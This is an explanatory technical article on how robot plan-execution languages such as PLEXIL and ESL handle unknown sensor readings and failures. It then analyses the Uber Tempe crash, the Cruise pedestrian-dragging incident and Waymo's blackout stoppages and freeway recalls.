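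The user guide contains some errors. Its entry for Skipped swaps true and false, listing a waiting node as skipped when its parent's end condition becomes false or its parent's invariant becomes true. The 2007 semantics gives the correct values. The guide also places Finishing after Iteration_Ended for lists, although a list must wait for its active children before its run is over.

### A drive without a battery reading

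Suppose a rover has to drive 10 metres to a rock. In simplified notation, the node might look like this:

```
DriveToRock:
    StartCondition      time >= 10:00
    PreCondition        battery > 30
    InvariantCondition  battery > 20
    ExitCondition       time > 10:20
    EndCondition        drive_over
    PostCondition       at_rock
    Command             drive(10)
```

Here `battery` is the latest reading in percent. If the sensor returns no value, the reading is unknown, and so is any comparison with it. PLEXIL combines such values with Kleene's "and" and "or", which give the same result whatever the order of their operands. This is safe because reading a value doesn't start a task.

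At 10:00 the start condition becomes true, but the battery sensor is returning no reading. If the programmer had put the battery test in the start condition, the node would stay in Waiting until a reading above 30 arrived. All the descriptions of PLEXIL give this same behavior.

Descriptions of PLEXIL differ on what happens when a precondition is unknown. According to the PLEXIL user guide, the node starts if its precondition "is not False", so the rover drives off without a battery reading. PLEXIL's language reference (2023) likewise lists only a false precondition as a reason to fail. In the 2007 semantics of Dowek and colleagues, the node starts only if the precondition is true. An unknown value makes it fail just as a false one does, so the rover stays put.

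A programmer can use PLEXIL's `isKnown` test to keep a missing reading from making a precondition unknown. If the battery reading is missing, the precondition `isKnown(battery) && battery > 30` is false, because "false and unknown" is false. The node then fails under either rule for unknown preconditions.

If the sensor works at 10:00 but stops responding at 10:05, the invariant becomes unknown and the rover drives on, even if its battery is down to 15%. In the user guide and both versions of the formal semantics, only a false invariant ends a node. The original specification by Estlin and colleagues is inconsistent on this point. Its section on invariants has the same rule, but under a more general passage, a node fails whenever its precondition, postcondition or invariant does not "evaluate to true", which would include unknown.

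If a node ended whenever its invariant was unknown, it could fail before its first sensor readings arrived. For example, one of the specification's sample invariants requires a temperature above 0 and a battery level above 20, and both readings are unknown when the plan starts. The sample plan also reads the battery only once every 100 seconds. A programmer who wants the drive to stop when the sensor fails can add `isKnown(battery)` to the invariant, and to the start condition as well, so that the drive doesn't begin before the first reading.

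At the end of the drive, the rover may have lost its position estimate, which makes `at_rock` unknown. Under the 2010 rules of Dowek and colleagues, which spell this step out for assignments, any postcondition that isn't true results in Failure. The user guide is inconsistent, since one passage gives Failure only for a false postcondition and another gives it for any that is "not satisfied". Suzuki and colleagues also preferred Failure in doubtful cases for their blender robot, but a false failure could have worse consequences for the rover than a repeated attempt. If the plan responds to Failure by driving 10 metres again, a rover that had reached the rock would drive into it or past it.

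The failure type is "postcondition failed" both when the rover is in the wrong place and when it doesn't know where it is. To tell the two apart, the plan has to test the position again, for example with `isKnown`.

PLEXIL distinguishes a late drive from a failed one. At 10:20 the exit condition becomes true, and the node ends as Interrupted, with its own failure type. The 2006 specification had no exit condition and put time limits in an invariant, so a drive that ran out of time was a Failure of the same type as one with a low battery. Such a condition is easy to get wrong. In the specification's sample Mars plan, the text requires the rover to abandon a drive that would arrive too late, but the invariant's comparison is reversed, so it would abort every drive that was on time.

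### When waiting is the wrong response

Waiting for a missing reading is cautious for a drive but not for a task that protects the rover. The heater in the 2006 example starts when the temperature is below 0 °C. If the thermometer fails before the heater starts, the start condition stays unknown and the heater never comes on, however cold it gets. If it fails while the heater is on, the end condition stays unknown and the heating task never ends.

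An unknown repeat condition can also hold up a plan. Dowek and colleagues use the example of a rover that drives one metre, takes a picture and repeats this as long as its wheel isn't stuck. If the wheel sensor stops responding, the rover stands still, which is sensible. But according to the user guide's list of triggers, the node leaves Iteration_Ended only when its repeat condition becomes true or false. Until then, any task that has to wait for the drive to finish, such as a call to Earth, can't start.

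When the condition of an "if" statement is unknown, PLEXIL runs the "else" branch, so the wording of the condition matters, as it did for the delivery robot's door. A rover without a battery reading will recharge if the plan says "if the battery is above 30, drive, else recharge", but it will drive if the plan says "if the battery is 30 or below, recharge, else drive".

By default, a node's start condition, precondition, invariant and postcondition are all true. A node with these defaults starts at once, doesn't stop when the battery is low, and ends as Success without checking the result.

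Even the default end condition for commands is permissive. A command node finishes when the executive receives a command handle, a kind of acknowledgement. A drive node can therefore finish while the rover is still driving, and a picture node that waits for it would then take its picture while the rover is moving. PLEXIL also provides a "synchronous command", which waits until the action itself has ended.

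A command node also ends if the rover rejects the command or the command fails. Since the default postcondition is true, a rejected drive command would count as Success. The programmer has to add a postcondition that checks whether the rover moved.

### Stopping a command

If the battery falls to 20% during the drive, the invariant becomes false and the node enters Failing. The executive sends an abort request and waits for the rover to acknowledge that the drive is over. The node then moves to Iteration_Ended, or to Finished if the failure came from its parent. Nav2's behavior tree, by contrast, moves on without waiting for an acknowledgment.

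The rules set no time limit for the acknowledgement. If it never arrives, the node stays in Failing, and its parent can't finish, because a list waits until all its children are in Waiting or Finished. Nodes can read one another's states and when they entered them, so the programmer can handle this with a neighboring node that starts when the drive has been in Failing for, say, 30 seconds. Clean-up generally has to be done in neighboring nodes, because a failing list aborts its children before they can run any clean-up of their own.

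An assignment is easier to undo. According to PLEXIL's *Node State Diagrams* (2025), an aborted assignment restores the variable's previous value. Earlier software and the 2010 rules set the variable to unknown instead, but the developers agreed that restoring the old value was better. The old value of a variable inside the program is still correct, but a rover that has driven 6 of its 10 metres has moved, so the plan needs a new position reading before it can continue.

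Deliberate cancellation also changed between versions. In version 4, a waiting node finishes as soon as its exit condition becomes true. Version 6 ignores the exit condition until the node starts, as the designers originally intended.

### Old readings within one step

The executive responds to events, such as a changed reading, an expired timer or an acknowledgement. It first updates all the nodes that can change state, as if simultaneously, in what PLEXIL calls a micro step. Those changes may allow other nodes to change, so more micro steps follow. The whole series, called a macro step, ends when no node can change further or when the executive has to assign a variable or send a command.

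During a macro step, the executive reads each external value once and reuses it, which keeps its decisions consistent. Suppose one node drives if the battery is above 30% and another recharges otherwise. If each node took its own reading, the first could get 30.1% and the second 29.9%, and both would start.

The disadvantage is that the world can change before the step ends. Suppose a macro step takes 200 milliseconds. The executive reads "wheel free" at the start, the wheel jams after 50 milliseconds, and a drive node checks its precondition after 150. The stored reading is still "wheel free", so the executive sends the drive command at the end of the step. It handles the jam only in a later step, when an invariant can stop the drive. The PLEXIL user guide mentions this risk and adds that an event may also be out of date after waiting too long in the queue.

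The value "unknown" doesn't help here, because the stored reading is an ordinary "true". Checking the age of the reading may not help either. PLEXIL's overview (2021) describes time as another external state, so the executive may also be using a stored value for the current time. Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues, in *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, consider taking a fresh reading for every change of state, but note that this can require a lot of computation. A delay of a fifth of a second rarely matters for a slow rover, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time.

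### Cognizant failure in ESL

ESL, the Execution Support Language, is an older and simpler design. Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described it in 1997 as an extension of Lisp. It follows a principle called cognizant failure, under which engineers accept that they can't prevent every failure and design each action to detect its own failures, so that the program can respond.

When an ESL action fails, it signals a named failure, such as a broken device. The surrounding code contains recovery procedures for particular failures and can limit the number of retries. This approach assumes that outcomes sort easily into success and failure. Gat defended it by arguing that it matches how people think about actions. It also lets a programmer write the normal course of a task separately from the recovery procedures.

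The assumption holds for many devices. A valve with a switch at each end of its travel is open, closed or stuck, and a gripper with a force sensor either holds a sample or doesn't. A programmer can also make named failures more specific than PLEXIL's failure types, for example by defining separate names for "valve stuck" and "no reading". ESL was part of the Remote Agent software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for several days in May 1999.

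A battery reading that disappears for two seconds during a drive fits this scheme less well, because the programmer has to specify in each monitor whether to signal a failure or carry on. In PLEXIL, the condition can stay unknown for those two seconds, and the language's rules determine whether the node waits or continues. Once the task is over, however, PLEXIL also has to classify it as Success or Failure.

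PLEXIL also supports Gat's style. Its "Try" node works like a fallback with memory, and its "CheckedSequence" like a sequence with memory. A plain "Sequence" currently stops at the first failure too, but PLEXIL's developers warn that a future release may let it continue after a failure.

### What formal verification found

In 2007, Dowek and colleagues used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that PLEXIL is deterministic, meaning that a plan always behaves the same way given the same series of readings. Engineers can therefore record the readings from a real run and replay them in a simulator to find out why a rover stopped. The researchers also found that PLEXIL is compositional only under certain assumptions. When those hold, engineers can work out a plan's behavior from that of its parts.

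*Model Checking Abstract PLEXIL Programs with SMART* (Siminiceanu, 2007) used exhaustive search to check PLEXIL's shorthand constructs. They behaved as intended, provided the executive met certain requirements for the timing of micro steps.

The 2010 semantics consists of rules that a computer can run, and running them exposed two design faults. Changes that should have been simultaneous happened one after another in some plans, and the rules produced infinite loops in others. Dowek and colleagues proposed corrections, which became part of the language's definition. Rocha and colleagues later built a graphical tool that checks properties of individual plans, such as whether an invariant always holds, and tested it on a simple cruise control.

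These results apply to the rules that the researchers formalized. They don't establish how a current executive treats an unknown precondition, and the software has changed since 2010, as its handling of aborted assignments shows. Before relying on either rule, a programmer can test a one-node plan in one of the simulators that come with PLEXIL.

Such tests are worthwhile because there are so many rules. Dalal (2014), who worked on PLEXIL at NASA's Ames Research Center, told a user that the language's flexibility makes it complex enough that describing how nodes execute takes more than a dozen diagrams.

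### Where PLEXIL has run

PLEXIL's list of applications (2024) consists mainly of prototypes, field tests and simulations. PLEXIL has operated a Mars drill prototype in the Canadian Arctic, systems in a test habitat for astronauts, and a K10 rover that photographed a larger rover from all sides. More recently, it has controlled a simulated ocean-world lander in OceanWATERS, an open-source NASA testbed.

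Several newer uses of PLEXIL are in aviation. *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications* (Dalal, 2019) describes projects that encode flight procedures, including some that human pilots normally carry out. One of these projects, the Autonomy Operating System, uses PLEXIL for navigation and has flown on autonomous rotorcraft drones.

The list includes no spacecraft that PLEXIL has controlled in space. NASA engineers added PLEXIL to the flight software of LADEE, a Moon orbiter, as an experiment in responding automatically to conditions on board, but the experiment never flew. An early software design for EDSN, a group of small satellites, also used PLEXIL, but the final flight version did not.

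## The Uber test car that braked too late in Tempe

A PLEXIL condition can stay unknown until a reading arrives. When the driving software in Uber's test cars couldn't tell what type of object was on the road, it instead assumed that the object was standing still. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

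The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a test route. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the data the car had recorded and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### From detection to impact

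The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted each object's path and planned the car's movements around it.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
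| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane, or static |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency recognized |
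| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | operator turns the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a static object and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked. (According to preliminary findings reported by Fortune (2018), the software recognized the emergency at 1.3 seconds.) The car was already slowing slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next intersection.

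### How a new label erased an object's history

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted paths:

1. It gave the object a label.
2. The label determined the object's goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane had the goal of travelling along that lane, while an "other" object had no goal.
3. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it.

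Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar detected an object with no history, which the software labeled "other". The software could not calculate the object's speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. A second later the label changed to "vehicle", and the software again had no history to use. After another 0.3 seconds with the same label, it had enough history for a new prediction, but it predicted that the object would drive along its lane, as it expected a vehicle to do.

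The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the person's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Her position and motion were measurable all the same. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median, the strip dividing the two directions of traffic. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the median. She had therefore covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 1.8 metres per second. The program could have stored this separately from the label:

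```
type:      unknown
position:  6 m from the median
velocity:  1.8 m/s towards the car's lane
```

If she kept walking at that speed, she would enter the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact and be near the middle of it when the car arrived. This rough estimate matches the recorded data, in which the software placed her partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before the impact.

Such simple predictions often work for human motion. *Open-World Object Motion Anticipation via Meta-Learned Semantic Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier research in which constant-velocity models explained a surprising amount of it. Newer software can also predict motion without any labels. In *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide a lidar map of the surroundings into cells and predict how far the contents of each cell will move.

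Labels are still useful for prediction. *CANMOT* (2026) points out that a vehicle's steering limits how far it can move sideways, whereas a pedestrian can step in any direction. But a wrong label can cause a wrong prediction even if the label never changes. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some tracking history and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Keeping the full history would have helped only if her measured sideways motion had outweighed the goal that came with the label.

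*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a temporal logic for checking what a car's software detects. One sample rule requires the software to label an object within 1 second of detecting it and to keep that label afterward. The Uber software broke this rule 4.2 seconds before the impact. The paper's monitor checks recordings, so it could have exposed the changing labels in earlier test drives but could not have detected them in real time.

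### One second of action suppression

The software had two limits on braking. It could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²), and the braking could build up by at most 5 m/s² per second (5 m/s³). An emergency was a situation in which avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit. The software then followed these rules:

1. Hold back the planned braking for one second, while checking the hazard and looking for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during that second but received no alert when it began.
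2. If the collision is now avoidable within the limits, brake as hard as they allow.
3. If it isn't, sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually.

These rules almost never allowed hard braking for a real hazard. An emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car was closer and needed even more. The second rule could apply only if the danger had eased, for example because the pedestrian had moved out of the way.

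During the second in which the system suppressed braking, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph. It averaged 41.85 mph, or 18.7 metres per second, so it travelled about 18.7 metres, from about 22 metres from the point of impact to less than 4 metres away.

The next table gives the car's estimated speed at impact if it had braked at 1.2 seconds and the brakes had responded instantly. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

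| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Planned slowing only, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | about 30 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | 0 mph, after about 21 metres |

Removing the one-second delay while keeping both limits would have reduced the impact speed by about 9 mph and the impact energy by about 40%, but it would not have prevented the collision. The car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within those limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. Because of the incorrect path predictions, it had already missed that point when action suppression began.

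### Waiting for certainty or acting in time

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that didn't exist. Without the delay, a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. A car that stops suddenly in fast traffic may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

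Waiting is useful if better information is likely to arrive while the car can still avoid the collision. From the first detection at 5.6 seconds before impact until about 2.2 seconds before, the software could have kept collecting evidence and still stopped within its limits. Instead, it imposed its wait after that point, when each additional metre travelled before braking increased the impact speed.

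The right threshold for braking also depends on how bad each mistake is. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, braking is better once the probability of a collision exceeds about 1%.

The car could also have responded in stages. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second lowers the speed by about 7 mph, which is easier for following traffic to handle than an emergency stop. The car can then speed up again if the alarm is false, and it needs less distance to stop if the alarm is real.

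The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in software under development. But it objected to combining this delay with a rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they removed protection that would have reduced the harm.

### The software, the operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

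The statement of probable cause does not include software faults. The findings describe the incorrect labels and path predictions as limitations whose risk Uber had failed to manage. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but the software had no goal for such people.

The contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the self-driving division had a technical safety team but no separate division or manager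 for operational safety.

Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

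The NTSB also listed as factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not decide legal liability. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) reports that prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable in 2019 and that the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family.

### Uber's changes and its own simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also let braking build up four times as fast, at up to 20 m/s³.

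Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on, after Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. Each car again had two operators, and a new camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. That result may not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash. A car's braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45 mph, so at the lower speed its software can wait for more evidence before braking.

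When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the new version correctly labeled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided the collision.

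Uber ran this test itself, and the NTSB reported the result without describing an independent repetition. The new software also included many changes, so the simulation can't show how much each one helped. Because the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian, the test doesn't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough if the software had kept changing how it classified her.

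## The Cruise robotaxi that moved after a collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to move again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Like Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's software had to decide whether to brake before a collision, but it also had to decide what to do afterwards.

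Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the events in a partly redacted analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timeline with a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

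| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | she leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | the Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | the software first loses track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | she lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | the software commands braking and steering |
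| 0 | 18.6 | the front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | the left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | the robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | it starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | a mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | the robotaxi comes to rest |

Braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have narrowly avoided the collision, but the software took about half a second longer to brake. Exponent estimated that a human driver would need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react and would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It also did not react to a collision a few feet away that its cameras had recorded.

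### How the collision type selected the response

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose what to do after a collision from the type of road user involved, the location of the impact and its severity. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic. In others it stayed where it was. Nav2 chooses its recoveries by error code in a similar way. On October 2, the decision came down to this:

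```
object:    not a vehicle, so treat as a person   (correct)
location:  side                                  (wrong, it was the front)
response:  pull over                             (for the front: stay stopped)
```

The software handled uncertainty about the object well. It treated any unidentified object as a person, whereas Uber's software had assumed that an unknown object would stand still. Cruise's software was classifying the woman only intermittently by then, but its response was unaffected because "pedestrian" and "unclassified" led to the same branch.

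The impact location had no such cautious default. In the published description, an impact is at the front, rear, left or right. Just before the collision, the robotaxi's sensors had a poor view of the road directly in front of the bumper. According to Exponent's analysis, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the lidar sensors could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, although "close to the car, exact position unclear" would have been a fair description of the evidence.

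The program could have had a separate branch for an "unknown" location, in which the car stayed stopped and called for help. The wrong label bypassed any such precaution, because a program that selects its response by label doesn't check whether a recognized label is correct.

A label also leaves out how strong the evidence for it was. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. If "side" is right 95% of the time and someone is under the car the other 5%, the car should stay put. But if the software passes on only the label "side", the rest of the program gets the same input whether the probability was 95% or 99.99%.

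### What else the car had recorded

Several other pieces of evidence pointed to a person in front of the car or underneath it:

- The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before it lost her. A person whom a car has just hit nearby can't leave the scene within two seconds.
- A quarter of a second before the impact, the robotaxi had braked for an object directly ahead.
- The anti-lock brakes responded when the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control responded 3.8 seconds after the impact, when her body resisted the car's motion.
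- A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and searched for another. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was even though the software had misclassified the collision.

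The robotaxi stopped dragging the woman because of another misdiagnosis. Its left rear wheel was on her leg and no longer turned in step with the others, which the software interpreted as a failed wheel speed sensor. Without this error, the robotaxi could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Cruise ranked such malfunctions in five "degraded states", each with its own response:

| State | Condition | Response |
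|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless malfunction | keep driving for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | tolerable malfunction in a safety system | finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then return for repair |
| 3 | malfunction that puts safe driving at risk | pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | partial loss of the main driving system | slow down gradually and steer to a safe place |
| 5 | total loss of the main driving system | stop quickly in the lane |

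These states measure how well the car can still drive, not how accurately it tracks its surroundings. All the robotaxi's parts were working when it hit the woman, so losing track of a person did not put it in a degraded state. It entered one because of a suspected fault in one wheel sensor.

### Why a stable stop may not be the safest choice

Cruise designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a driverless car should enter when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, an industry standard that defines levels of driving automation. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Moving to a better stopping place can be more dangerous than staying put.

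The robotaxi came to a stable stop 1.78 seconds after the impact. Koopman argues that before a car moves again, it should locate every pedestrian and cyclist nearby, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about 5 seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them saw the pedestrian land on the hood and heard the bumps, so even a ten-second wait might have given someone time to keep the car in place.

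Uber's action suppression delayed braking by a second when the car had little distance left to stop. Cruise's robotaxi had already stopped and could have waited, but it moved almost at once. Waiting also has risks, since another car may hit a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have favored pulling over because its stranded cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and drawn public criticism.

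On November 2, 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. It reported that the car would have remained stationary on October 2 if its collision detection software had been updated. Cruise did not explain in the recall report whether the update made the software better at locating an impact or changed the response to a side impact. It estimated that without a fix, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

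California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise never resumed driverless service at its earlier scale. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by then.

### Waymo's cars in a blackout

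In some uncertain situations, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relied on the opposite policy of having the car stop and request guidance from a person. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

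Waymo (2026) also told the state regulator that a car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request. Requests began to rise well above the usual number at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

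A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. If requests then drop to 30 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour. The real numbers are not public, because Waymo declined to say at a city hearing how many remote operators it had for its fleet, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

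Robotaxis' requests for help are usually largely unrelated, but in a blackout hundreds of cars send the same request at once, and those that stop to wait block the others. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. He suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would.

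*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already in the street.

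Smith has argued that the minimal risk condition should have to meet a minimum standard. He would accept a car that keeps moving safely or reaches that condition while it waits for help. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he says it arguably belongs at level 3 of the SAE standard, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must manage without one.

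Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context. That one decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations, but a mistake in it would affect every car in the region.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

A car can request help only if it detects that something is wrong. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to overtake police cars that were holding back freeway traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

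On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the agency considered the cars' repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard. The entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips in the rest of the country too, but its cars kept driving on city streets.

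Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo attributed the cars' entry into closed lanes to unusual circumstances. At the end of November, it was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways. If the software mistook a closed lane for an open one, it would have registered no uncertainty that could trigger a request for help.

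A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on November 6. If the car treated the hidden signal as withdrawn, it made a similar mistake to the Cruise robotaxi, which lost sight of a pedestrian and then drove as if she were no longer there.

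### Pulling over, staying put and asking

Each of the three policies depends on different assumptions:

| Policy | What the car needs to know | What the policy assumes about time |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | that the way is clear, with nobody under the car, and where it can stop | clearing the lane is more urgent than checking again |
| Stay put | that its present position is safe enough | help will arrive before the stopped car causes harm |
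| Ask a person | that its own judgment is doubtful | an answer will arrive before the wait causes harm |

After hitting a person, a car can combine the last two by staying still and asking the remote staff what to do. It should not move by itself after a timeout, because the lack of a reply is not evidence that the space under the car is empty. If the staff don't answer, the car can call the emergency services.

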